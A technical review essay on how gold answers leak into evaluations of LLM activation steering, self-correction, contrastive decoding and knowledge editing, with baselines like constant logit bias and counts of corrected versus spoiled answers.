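In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) chose the steering layer separately for each input. They measured *steerability*, which is how quickly the log-probability of the desired answer rises relative to the undesired one as steering gets stronger. When they used labels to find the best layer for each input, average steerability was 55% higher than with one fixed layer in one model and 86% higher in another. Some gain was guaranteed, because choosing the best layer for each input can't do worse than using a fixed layer. They then trained a small network to predict the layer from the prompt, and its gains on new inputs were about 19% and 12%.

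They also tested on TruthfulQA. Choosing the layer for a method that computes a separate vector for each prompt raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's average steerability from 0.89 to 3.18, but the share of questions on which steering pushed in the right direction rose only from 69% to 71%. Most of the improvement therefore came from a stronger effect on questions where steering already pushed in the right direction. Steerability also doesn't measure whether the model's final answer was correct.

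That method learns from what Gadgil and colleagues call oracle steering vectors. Each vector is the difference between the model's states after processing the desired answer and the undesired answer to one input. Adding such a vector during a test would leak the answer to the model, but using it as a training target is legitimate because the network has to predict the vector for a new prompt without access to either answer.

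*Steering When Necessary* (2025) adds another setting to tune, a threshold that determines which inputs to steer. On TruthfulQA, the combined score for truthful and informative answers was best at a threshold of 0.4 and dropped sharply at 0.6, while the multiple-choice scores were best at 0.5.

### An oracle as a ceiling

In *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026) openly use an oracle as an upper bound and a training target. They steered two 8-billion-parameter models towards six personality traits and beliefs. The "gold" answer to each question is the one that fits the trait, so none of their results measure factual truth. For conscientiousness, the gold answer is "yes" to "It is important to be organized and tidy" and "no" to "I am flighty and irresponsible".

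The procedure has three stages:

1. For each test question, try all 4,960 sets of three layers and keep the set that most increases the probability of the gold answer. This is the oracle.
2. On separate training questions, steer one layer at a time and record how much each layer helps. Train a small network to predict the ranking of the layers from the prompt.
3. On a new question, steer the three layers that the network ranks highest, without looking at the gold answer.

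The label-free version recovered 93% of the oracle's gain in the probability of the gold answer on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 65% on Aya-Expanse-8B. These figures exclude questions where that probability was already at least 99%.

Their permutation control, which suggests what the network may have learned, steered each question with layers that the oracle had chosen for a different question about the same trait. When the two questions had the same gold answer, these layers produced on average 89% of the oracle's gain on Llama and 66% on Aya (calculated from their results for each trait), about as much as the trained network recovered. When the gold answers differed, the gain was much smaller. For one trait on Llama, it was 13 points instead of 30.

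Much of the oracle's advantage may therefore come from knowing whether the answer is "yes" or "no". That doesn't explain all of it, because a question's own layers beat the borrowed ones for every trait in both models. A good test would be to predict the answer with a classifier, then use one fixed set of layers for every predicted "yes" and another for every predicted "no", as in the two-push example. If this worked as well as the network, choosing layers for each question would add little.

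Nelwan and Wicaksono had already trained such a classifier, a logistic regression on 25 numbers summarising the prompt. The full system uses it in a gate that decides how many layers to steer, by checking whether each extra layer moves the model towards the predicted answer. To measure how much wrong predictions reduce the gain from steering, they compared this gate with one given the true answer. With predicted answers, the system kept 90% to 100% of the gain on Llama, depending on the trait, and essentially all of it on Aya. It lost little because the classifier was right on 96.6% of the test questions. The comparison changes only the gate, not the ranking of layers, which may also depend on the predicted answer.

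The classifier is accurate enough to be competitive with the steered model. The table compares them on Llama, with three steered layers and no gate.

| Trait | Probability of gold answer, unsteered | Probability of gold answer, steered | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to be conscious | 82% | 96% | 98% |
| Christianity | 69% | 89% | 100% |
| Wants to create allies | 81% | 97% | 89% |
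| Wants to maximise its impact | 77% | 94% | 93% |
| Conscientiousness | 82% | 96% | 98% |
| Wants to enhance its cognition | 74% | 93% | 98% |

The steered model's accuracy may be higher than these figures, which are probabilities. For example, a model that gives every gold answer a probability of 90% gets every question right under greedy decoding. Still, anyone who only wanted the matching "yes" or "no" could print the classifier's prediction. Steering is meant to change the model's behaviour more broadly, including the explanations it gives.

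The classifier's task is also unusually easy, because the wording of a statement usually shows whether it fits the trait. A classifier would need factual knowledge to do the same for factual questions, unless it could exploit clues in how the questions are written. We therefore can't expect 93% recovery on a benchmark like TruthfulQA.

The oracle remains useful for finding the limits of a method. In 206 test cases, the unsteered model strongly disfavored the gold answer. None of the layer-selection methods the team tried could reverse this in 155 of those cases, even with access to the gold answer, so a better label-free ranking of the same layers is unlikely to fix them.

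An oracle's apparent safety is less informative. A greedy version, which ranked the layers by their individual effects on the gold answer, never turned a correct answer into a wrong one. A fixed set of five layers for each trait, also chosen using gold answers, did so 249 times. But the greedy version could check each layer's effect on the gold answer first and avoid the harmful layers, which a user can't do.

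### Self-correction that stops when the answer is right

The same problem appeared earlier in research on *self-correction*, where a model reviews its answer and tries again. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) re-examined studies that had reported large gains. Those studies had used the correct answer to decide when to stop, so the model could not replace a correct first answer with a wrong one.

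The team repeated the procedure with up to two rounds of correction, then removed the labels and always ran both rounds. GSM8K is a set of grade-school maths problems, and CommonSenseQA has five options per question.

| | No correction | Stop when right | Two rounds, no labels | Random guesses, stop when right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 | |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 | 87.9 |
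| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 | |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 | 91.0 |

On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 gained 8.4 points with the labels. Without them, it fell to 75.1 after one round and 74.7 after two.

The last column shows the scores when the model's corrections are replaced with random guesses among the options not yet tried. After a wrong first answer, four options remain, so two guesses fix half the errors on average. GPT-3.5 fixed slightly more, 57%, but GPT-4 fixed only 19%. After four guesses, the random procedure would score 100%.

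The maths problems in GSM8K have no short list of options, so this baseline can't be used for them. A suitable alternative would be to ask the model the same question up to two more times, without any review, and stop when it is right. Both models ran at a temperature of 1, so some of the new answers would differ from the first. Only a larger gain than this repeated asking produces would show that reviewing the answer helped.

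The labels also made the review prompt more accurate. The model's task in that prompt was to find problems with its previous answer, and with oracle stopping it received the prompt only after a mistake, so there was always a problem to find. Without the labels, the model also received the prompt after correct answers, and GPT-3.5 changed many of them on CommonSenseQA.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a formula that shows how much oracle stopping can hide. Let $a$ be the initial accuracy, $r$ the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and $d$ the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

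$$\Delta = (1-a)\,r - a\,d$$

Oracle stopping sets $d$ to zero, so accuracy can't fall. The removed term matters most for accurate models. If a model starts at 90% and corrects 30% of its errors, spoiling 3.3% of its right answers cancels the gain. In one of Zhang's tests, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 122 of 3,270 answers and spoiled 159, so its accuracy fell by 1.1 points. With oracle stopping, the same revisions would have counted as a gain of 3.7 points.

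In a study of self-correction, *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) also used the correct answers openly. They showed small models the gold answer after each mistake and asked them to write themselves a hint that didn't reveal it. When the models retried those questions with their hints, accuracy rose by only 4.4 points on average. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that a model that can't find its mistake when shown the answer is unlikely to find it without the answer. The small gain is reasonable evidence that these models are poor at writing useful hints, especially since a retry with no hint might also have fixed some errors. But a model that writes poor hints might still correct itself by working through the problem again, so the result doesn't extend to every kind of self-correction.

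### Self-correction without labels

Newer studies find that self-correction without access to the correct answers sometimes helps, so the title of the 2023 paper is too sweeping for current models. Zhang tested 29 open models. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but in only 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which tests causal reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gain on GSM8K, at 25.5 points.

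Some of these gains probably come from fixing formatting. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) point out in *The Calibration Floor* that a marking program counts any answer it can't read as wrong, for example when the model ran out of space. A second pass gives the model another chance to produce a readable answer. They measured this effect separately from changes between two readable answers. In the 12 combinations of model and task where unreadable answers were common, formatting had the larger effect. In five smaller tests of two much larger models, revision raised accuracy by up to 27.5 points, but changes between readable answers contributed nothing to the net gain. Formatting may also explain part of Llama-3.1-8B's improvement in Zhang's test, since it started at 17.4%, far below GPT-3.5's 75.9% on the same benchmark in 2023.

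The strongest evidence for genuine self-correction comes from problems whose answers a model can check for itself. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Such values are hard to find, but a model or a user can easily check them without the gold answer by putting them into the formula. Revision raised accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 34.6% to 65.0% for Mistral Large. For each of the five models, it changed at most 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong.

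Without such a check, a score can rise even when the model revises its answers erratically. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 11.0% to 13.5%, although it abandoned 77% of its correct answers and corrected only 12% of its wrong ones. The score rose because the model started with far more wrong answers than correct ones.

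Answers to factual questions are usually hard to check. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) gave six models up to five rounds of revision on a small subset of TruthfulQA. Accuracy mostly levelled off after the first round or two. When the models wrote their own answers, early rounds corrected many misconceptions, but later rounds increasingly replaced right answers with wrong ones. When they chose from a list, they rarely changed their answers. Anyone who reported the best round for each question would again be using the correct answers to select the result, counting every early correction while ignoring later mistakes.

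A trained classifier can also decide when to revise. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, Zhang reports 80.8% accuracy without revision, 72.3% with revision every time, and 86.0% when a classifier used the first answer to decide whether to revise. These results are exploratory, because the saved records don't show whether the classifier was built without its test questions. A simpler baseline for yes-or-no questions would be to reverse the first answer whenever the classifier predicts it is wrong, without asking the model to revise. A classifier that decides when to revise can also miss most of the benefit of revision. On Corr2Cause, revising every time raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but accuracy stayed at 56.1% when the classifier decided.

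## Decoding corrections that ignore whether the answer is wrong

Contrastive decoding and DoLa don't use the gold answer to the question being answered, so they can't leak it as a per-question oracle does. They subtract a second set of scores from the model's own, on the theory that errors are stronger in the second set. If so, the subtraction should affect wrong answers differently from right ones. If it affects both the same way, any gain must come from something else, such as a better threshold between "yes" and "no".

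### How DoLa chooses a token

DoLa gets both sets of scores from the same model. At each token it goes through these steps:

1. Compute the model's usual probabilities $q_N$ from the last layer.
2. Take the states after several earlier layers, the *candidate layers*, and multiply each by the unembedding matrix, as if the model had stopped there.
3. Pick the candidate layer $M$ whose probabilities $q_M$ differ most from $q_N$. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions.
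4. Discard every token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability, and score the rest by
$$F(x) = \log\frac{q_N(x)}{q_M(x)}$$
5. Turn the scores into probabilities with softmax and choose a token.

For DoLa, Chuang and colleagues chose one range of candidate layers by two-fold validation on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions. Both halves favoured the top range in all four LLaMA models they tested. They then used that range for written answers to the same questions, so they evaluated it on questions they had used to choose it. This leak probably matters little, because MC1 on LLaMA-7B was 25.6% without DoLa, 32.2% with the chosen range and 32.0% with all the earlier layers as candidates.

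The best range depends on the task. On FACTOR, where a model must pick the true continuation of a news or Wikipedia passage, validation favoured the lowest range. Someone with a new kind of question would need labelled examples to choose a range.

### DoLa on other models

The gain on LLaMA-7B is repeatable. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a rise in MC1 from 25.3% to 34.6%. But when Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested DoLa on ten models from seven families in *Steering off Course*, MC1 rose only on LLaMA-7B (26% to 32%) and Pythia 6.9B (23% to 26%). It stayed the same on five models and fell on three, with the largest fall on Qwen 2 72B (44% to 39%). On FACTOR, only LLaMA-7B gained more than a point.

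They chose DoLa's settings by its MC1 score on the test questions, which should have favored DoLa, so the lack of improvement is more convincing. Some individual figures are less reliable. For Qwen 2 7B, the main table shows a loss of two points, but an appendix shows a gain of about two. Sun's tests on Llama 3 also showed no gain from DoLa.

A measurement in *PruneCD* (2025) suggests why newer models respond so little. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the early-layer probabilities that DoLa subtracts had an average entropy of 11.75, against 1.37 for the final layer. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, and a completely flat distribution over them would have an entropy of 11.76 nats. If $q_M$ is flat over $V$ tokens, then

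$$F(x) = \log q_N(x) + \log V$$

Every token gets the same bonus, softmax cancels it, and the model's probabilities stay as they were, apart from the discarded tokens.

The bonus doesn't cancel if the softmax is missing. Chuang and colleagues left it out for multiple choice on TruthfulQA because results were better without it. An option's score is the sum of its token scores, so a positive bonus on every token favours longer options, and the true options on TruthfulQA are sometimes the longest. Da Silva and colleagues showed how much this can matter by removing the second layer. They shifted LLaMA-7B's ordinary logits so that none was negative, added 20 to each and skipped the softmax.

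| LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA | MC1 | MC2 |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 25.7% | 40.6% |
| DoLa without softmax | 31.6% | 61.8% |
| Constant of 20, no second layer | 31.8% | 61.5% |
| DoLa with softmax | 31.8% | 52.0% |

Restoring the softmax removes nearly half of the MC2 gain, so that part probably came from answer length. The MC1 gain remains, so DoLa did more than reward long answers on this model.

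### What a selective correction has to do

Let $A$ be the right answer to a question and $B$ a wrong one, and let $\Delta$ be the model's own score for an answer minus its score in the second set. Contrastive decoding with strength $\alpha$ changes the lead of $A$ over $B$ by

$$\alpha\,(\Delta_A - \Delta_B)$$

To remove errors without creating others, this change has to be positive and large enough to put $A$ ahead where $B$ was leading, and it must not reverse the order where $A$ was already ahead. A simple way to check this is to count corrected and spoiled answers separately.

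Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, made a similar count for DoLa on 4,422 factual questions. DoLa removed 27 of the 324 errors to which Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave a probability of at least 95%, and kept 97.1% of the correct answers. If the model got about half of the questions right, as it did in the study's other tests, DoLa lost around 60 correct answers while removing 27 confident errors, which is a poor result. The net effect is unclear, though, because DoLa may also have fixed some less confident errors.

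### Image questions and the push towards "yes"

The most detailed tests of selectivity use models that answer questions about images. In the POPE benchmark, each question is whether a named object is in a picture, and the correct answer is "yes" for half of them. Answering "yes" when the object is absent is a *hallucination*. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) runs the model again on a noisy copy of the picture and subtracts the resulting scores from the original ones. The noise should make the model guess based on which objects usually appear together, so the subtraction should remove the effect of such guesses.

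Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, found that the noise instead cut the share of "yes" answers on one set of questions from 39.2% to 28.2%. Subtracting scores that lean towards "no" pushes the model towards "yes", and whether that helps depends on how often the model answered "yes" to begin with.

| Questions | Accuracy without VCD | Accuracy with VCD | "Yes" without VCD | "Yes" with VCD |
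|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO pictures, random objects | 87.1% | 88.6% | 39.2% | 46.4% |
| GQA pictures, misleading objects | 80.9% | 78.0% | 54.0% | 63.3% |

Two sham methods also improved scores on the COCO questions. Adding an instruction to answer "yes" if possible gave 87.6%, and changing every close call to "yes" gave 89.6%, more than VCD. A crude push toward "yes" can therefore produce gains as large as VCD's, though VCD may also push harder when the object is present.

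### Measuring selectivity

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, measured the push on each question. They asked LLaVA-v1.5-7B 9,000 POPE questions and computed its margin $m$ for "yes" on each. With $\alpha = 1$, VCD changes the margin to

$$m' = m + \Delta, \qquad \Delta = m_{\text{clear}} - m_{\text{noisy}}$$

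The model answered "yes" incorrectly to 257 questions and correctly to 3,453. A selective correction would push the 257 incorrect answers away from "yes" and leave the others alone. AUC here is the probability that a randomly chosen incorrect "yes" gets a stronger push away from "yes" than a randomly chosen correct one, so it is 0.5 if the push is unrelated to correctness.

The team also tested instruction contrastive decoding (ICD), which adds a misleading instruction to the second run, and self-introspective decoding (SID), which keeps only the least informative parts of the image.

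| Method | AUC | Average push on wrong "yes" | Average push on right "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 |
| ICD | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 |
| SID | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 |

VCD's AUC is indistinguishable from chance (95% interval 0.49 to 0.55), and it pushed 96.5% of the hallucinations further towards "yes". ICD pushes in the right direction, but only by 0.17 logits, which will rarely change an answer because the median margin was 3.16. SID separates the two groups by a useful 1.5 logits, but it still moves the average hallucination towards "yes".

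An AUC near 0.5 could also mean that the test is not sensitive enough to detect a selective push. To check this, Bendre and colleagues built a selective push themselves. They trained a probe on the model's internal states to predict whether the object was in the picture, and scored it only on questions left out of its training. They then pushed each answer away from "yes" in proportion to the predicted chance that the object was absent. This *oracle* push had an AUC of 0.885.

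Next, they mixed small amounts of selective push into VCD's push. The test detected an addition of 0.15 logits, whereas VCD's average push was 3.64. If even a twentieth of VCD's push had been selective in this way, the test should have detected it. The probe's success also shows that the model contained the information needed for a selective correction. But the run on the noisy picture still contained much of the same information, so subtracting that run cancels part of the useful signal.

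The AUC test leaves out questions that the model answered "no", although most of the model's errors were among them. The model missed 1,047 of the 4,500 objects that were present. A push towards "yes" is right for those questions, so a fair assessment of VCD has to include them.

### One constant for every question

Bendre and colleagues therefore replaced the push with a single number and added it to the margin on all 9,000 questions. This is the direct logit bias used earlier to check steering vectors.

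| Accuracy on POPE | VCD | ICD | SID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 85.49% | 85.47% | 85.47% |
| The method itself | 85.04% | 85.04% | 85.89% |
| The method's average push, as a constant | 86.48% | 84.93% | 86.43% |
| Best constant | 86.86% | 86.89% | 86.89% |

A constant contains no information about any picture, yet the best one beats all three methods. We can see how from the counts. Greedy decoding found 3,453 of the 4,500 present objects and wrongly reported 257 of the 4,500 absent ones:

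$$\frac{3{,}453 + 4{,}243}{9{,}000} = 85.5\%$$

The model missed four times as many objects as it invented, so its threshold for "yes" was too high. If the margins for present and absent objects follow two normal distributions with the same spread, these counts give a sensitivity $d'$ of 2.31. With a constant added to every margin to make the two error rates equal, the model would find about 3,942 objects and wrongly report about 558. It would gain 489 right answers and lose 301, raising accuracy to 87.6%. The real gain was smaller because the margins don't fit this assumption exactly.

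Sensitivity stays at 2.31 throughout because adding a constant does not change how the model ranks the questions, and that ranking contained all the useful information. In this example, accuracy rises, but hallucinations more than double.

VCD did worse. Based on its accuracy and share of "yes" answers, the model found about 290 more objects with VCD than with greedy decoding, but also reported about 335 more that weren't there. VCD is meant to reduce hallucinations, but it more than doubled them on this test. Sensitivity fell to about 2.08, which means the model's ranking of the questions also got worse.

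Bendre and colleagues chose the best constant on the test questions, which is circular, but the effect should be small because they tuned only one number on a large test. At 87% accuracy, a score on 9,000 questions has a standard deviation of 0.35 points. If the sweep amounted to 50 equally good settings with a correlation of 0.8 between their scores, picking the best would add less than 0.4 points by luck, and the observed gain was 1.4 points. Setting the constant to VCD's average push avoids the problem, since computing that average requires no gold answers, and this constant still beat VCD by 1.4 points.

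### Captions and the plausibility filter

Describing a picture freely involves no yes-or-no threshold, so gains on that task need another explanation. The most likely one is the filter on improbable tokens that these methods take from Li and colleagues. Yin and colleagues give an example in which a model assigns 91.2% probability to "no", the correct answer, and 8.8% to "yes". Ordinary sampling picks "yes" about one time in eleven. The filter removes "yes" because its probability is less than a tenth of that of "no", so the model always answers correctly, as it would with greedy decoding.

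Bendre and colleagues compared these effects on captions for 500 pictures. The table shows the share of LLaVA-v1.5-7B's captions that mention an absent object.

| Method | Captions with an absent object |
|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% |
| VCD (filter and contrast) | 57.2% |
| SID (filter and contrast) | 51.8% |
| Sampling with the filter only | 53.4% |
| Filter and random noise matched to VCD | 51.4% |
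| Filter and random noise matched to SID | 51.5% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% |

The noise had the same average and spread as the adjustments it replaced. It did as well as SID and better than VCD, so the particular values those methods compute added nothing measurable. These results don't show that noise improves captions, because the standard deviation of a single score is about 2 points with 500 pictures, and the filter alone could account for them. Greedy decoding had the lowest rate on all three models tested, so reports of a gain over sampling should include it as a baseline.

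### Some contrastive methods are selective

Not every method that subtracts one set of scores from another fails in these ways. In *CONCOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on 2,000 pictures, each paired with five candidate objects, only one of which was present. They took the scores before any filter and counted the answers each method changed. AvisC, another method, uses the model's attention to alter its internal representation of the image.

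| Method | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | | | 71.1% |
| VCD | 62 | 100 | 69.2% |
| ICD | 135 | 8 | 77.5% |
| SID | 288 | 81 | 81.5% |
| AvisC | 255 | 15 | 83.1% |

VCD fails again, but ICD and AvisC correct many errors and make very few correct answers wrong. ICD's success depends on the model, and it lowered accuracy from 21.8% to 12.8% on the larger InstructBLIP. AvisC helped in all eight combinations of model and question format. It would be useful to add a baseline that gives each list position a constant bonus, to test whether contrastive decoding works partly by cancelling a preference for certain positions.

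Results on yes-or-no questions are harder to attribute to a constant correction. AvisC raised the share of present objects that the model found from 74.4% to 76.0%, and lowered the share of absent objects that it reported as present from 8.1% to 7.0%. A constant correction would move both shares in the same direction.

On the same questions, SID seems to have moved the threshold and slightly improved the ranking. Sensitivity calculated from Chen and colleagues' figures rose from 2.05 to 2.13 with SID and to 2.18 with AvisC, but fell to 1.99 with VCD. Chen and colleagues attribute SID's gain to a bias towards "yes" because both shares rose, but this overlooks the apparent improvement in ranking. A comparison with the best constant, like the one Bendre and colleagues ran, would show whether that improvement is worth having.

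### When the passage contains the answer

*Context-aware decoding*, which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the same subtraction to questions that come with a passage of text. It runs the model with and without the passage and amplifies the difference:

$$s = (1+\alpha)\,s_{\text{with}} - \alpha\,s_{\text{without}}$$

The formula amplifies whatever the passage adds, whether true or false. *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (2024) reports that Shi and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$ for conflicts between passage and model. Suppose that, without a passage, a model gives Seattle a score of 5 and Olympia 4 as the capital of Washington State. A passage naming Olympia raises its score to 4.8, still below Seattle's. With $\alpha = 1$, Olympia gets 5.6 and wins. If the passage had instead named Tacoma and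 raised its score from 4 to 4.8, the model would have answered Tacoma.

Using a passage is legitimate when the user has it too. The gain comes from reading evidence, so we can infer little from it about what the model already knew. The right baseline for context-aware decoding is ordinary decoding with the same passage in the prompt. Comparing it with a model that never saw the passage would credit the decoding rule with the passage's contribution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that accuracy is 40% without the passage, 70% with it in an ordinary prompt, and 73% with context-aware decoding. The decoding rule then contributed 3 of the 33 points gained.

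*From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) describes a common benchmark, NQ-Swap, that replaces the correct name in each passage with another and tests whether the model follows the passage instead of its own knowledge. The expected answer is therefore often false, so a high score measures how well the model follows the passage, not how truthful it is. Because the passage's answer always counts as correct, a method that always pushes the model towards the passage has an advantage, just as a constant push towards "no" would on a test where every answer is "no". *CoCoA* (2025) points out that a fixed $\alpha$ can over-correct when the passage and the model already agree. A test of selectivity would mix accurate, mistaken and irrelevant passages. A selective method would follow the accurate ones more often than an ordinary prompt does, without also following more of the mistaken ones.

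Gold answers can still leak through the choice of passage. If researchers keep only passages that contain the gold answer, they have used that answer to prepare the input, and the score is an upper limit for a system with perfect search. To estimate what a user would get, they need to run the search on the question alone and keep whatever it returns.

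## Knowledge editing, where the answer is an input

Steering and decoding methods are supposed to work without the answer to the question, but an editing method needs it. A successful edit therefore shows how well the method inserts answers, not what the model already knew. The answer can also leak to the edited model while the tester is scoring it, and this leakage has made editing methods look much better than they are.

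### How ROME writes a fact

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), the method of Meng and colleagues, changes one matrix in one layer. Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward block, which processes one token position at a time. Meng and colleagues treat the block's second matrix, $W$, as a lookup table. It receives a vector $k$ (the *key*) that identifies the subject, and it returns $Wk$ (the *value*), which carries facts about that subject. An edit takes three steps, shown here for the one that moves the Space Needle to Paris:

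1. **Find the key.** Run the model on the subject's name, "Space Needle", after various short random passages. Average the vectors that reach $W$ at the last token of the name. The average is $k_*$.
2. **Find the value.** Search for an output vector $z$ that makes the model continue the prompt $p$ with the target answer $o^*$:
$$v_* = \arg\min_z \left[-\log P_z(o^* \mid p) + D(z)\right]$$
The penalty $D(z)$ grows if the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" drifts from the original. The search also averages over random opening passages, which the formula leaves out.
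3. **Change the matrix** so that the key returns the new value:
$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that turn up in a sample of Wikipedia text, and it keeps the disturbance to other stored facts small. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ confirms that the edit does what it should:

$$\hat{W}k_* = Wk_* + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_* = v_*$$

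The target answer enters in step 2 and reaches the weights through $v_*$.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset they built from false targets, such as the claim that the Space Needle is in Paris. In the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, the false target was more probable than the true answer in 16.3% of cases before editing and 99.9% afterwards. Because the targets are false, the increase almost certainly comes from answer injection, as intended, and not from knowledge the model already had. Editing a benchmark's gold answers into a model and then running the benchmark would likewise test the editor.

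### A successful edit says little about storage

Meng and colleagues chose which layer to edit by *causal tracing*. They ran the model normally, then added noise to the subject's tokens so that the model no longer gave the correct answer. In a third run they kept the noise but restored the original state at one token and layer, and measured how much of the correct answer's probability came back. Restoring the state had a strong effect in the middle layers at the subject's last token. ROME also worked best there, which they took as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts.

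Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this one fact at a time. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, traced each one, and edited it at nine different layers. They scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the false target, as a share of the largest possible rise:

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

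Tracing effects did little to predict edit success, though they should predict it if facts are easiest to change where the model stores them. The correlation between the two was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default in this model, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

One reason for caution is that ROME averaged above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. However, Hase and colleagues found similar results with paraphrased prompts, other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact. Across those tasks and methods, tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation.

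They suggest that an edit at one layer can override what the other layers contribute, because information builds up gradually in the residual stream. If so, an edit can succeed at a layer that never held the fact. They conclude that causal tracing shows where the information is during the computation, not where a change works best. Their evidence comes from short English prompts and two older models.

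A successful edit also does not show that the old fact is gone. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) trained a prefix of 16 input vectors to restore the original answers to 1,000 edited facts, then tested it on 1,000 other edited facts. The edits had succeeded in 85% to 97% of cases, depending on the method and model. With the prefix before the prompt, the edited models returned to their original top prediction for an average of 80% of the test facts. A prefix of ordinary text tokens restored that prediction for 49%. The prefix can't have contained the test answers because it was trained on different facts. It may have learned which answers are common, but that seems unlikely to explain the 80% rate.

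### Three marks out of four for a wrong answer

The second entry point is the scoring. Suppose an editor tries to make a model say that the computer scientist Watts Humphrey worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and suppose each word of the target is one token. The edit fails, and the model would answer "Harvard University in Cambridge". Under teacher forcing, the tester asks for one token at a time and always shows the model the correct preceding tokens:

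| Answer so far, supplied by the tester | Model's next token | Correct token | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | Harvard | Massachusetts | 0 |
| Massachusetts | Institute | Institute | 1 |
| Massachusetts Institute | of | of | 1 |
| Massachusetts Institute of | Technology | Technology | 1 |

The model scores 75% for an answer it would never have given. Left to write its own answer, it would match none of the four tokens. In general, for a target $y^*$ of $n$ tokens, the teacher-forced score is

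$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\arg\max_{y} P(y \mid q,\, y^*_1,\dots,y^*_{i-1}) = y^*_i\right]$$

The leak inflates scores through partial credit. If the tester required all four tokens to be right, teacher forcing would give the same result as greedy decoding cut off after four tokens, because a model that picks each correct token when given the correct preceding ones would also generate them all on its own.

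Partial credit can mislead even without teacher forcing. If the model had freely written "Illinois Institute of Technology", it would also have matched three of the four tokens. This is a poor way to score the answer, but it doesn't help the model produce it.

The formula also contains $n$, the length of the gold answer. Testers often score only the first $n$ tokens, so a model that writes "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" and then adds "is where he studied, but he worked in Illinois" is scored as fully correct. A user doesn't know $n$ and would read the whole reply.

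Teacher forcing gives high scores even to unedited models. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 questions from ZsRE, a standard editing benchmark. The model's answer disagreed with the benchmark's on about two thirds of them. On those questions, it never produced the benchmark's exact wording but still scored 37.6% under teacher forcing. Reports of teacher-forced scores should therefore include the unedited model's score for comparison.

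### From 96% to 38.5%

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much these habits matter. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets, and edited the correct answers into models that had answered the questions incorrectly. They made each edit separately, starting from the original model.

The table gives the results of six editing methods on Llama-2-7b-chat. FT-M fine-tunes part of the model on the new answer, and MEND uses a trained network to predict the weight change. ROME edits one layer, while MEMIT spreads a similar edit over several. GRACE and WISE keep the original weights and store edits in an added memory.

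| Method | Usual editing test | Free answer, marked by a judge |
|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0% | 61.1% |
| MEND | 94.2% | 33.3% |
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% |
| GRACE | 98.3% | 1.2% |
| WISE | 99.8% | 21.6% |
| Average | 96.8% | 38.5% |

Across all three models in the study, including Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b, the averages were 95.6% and 38.9%. (MEND couldn't run on Llama-3-8b.) The new questions were not the main cause of the drop, because scores also fell from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact.

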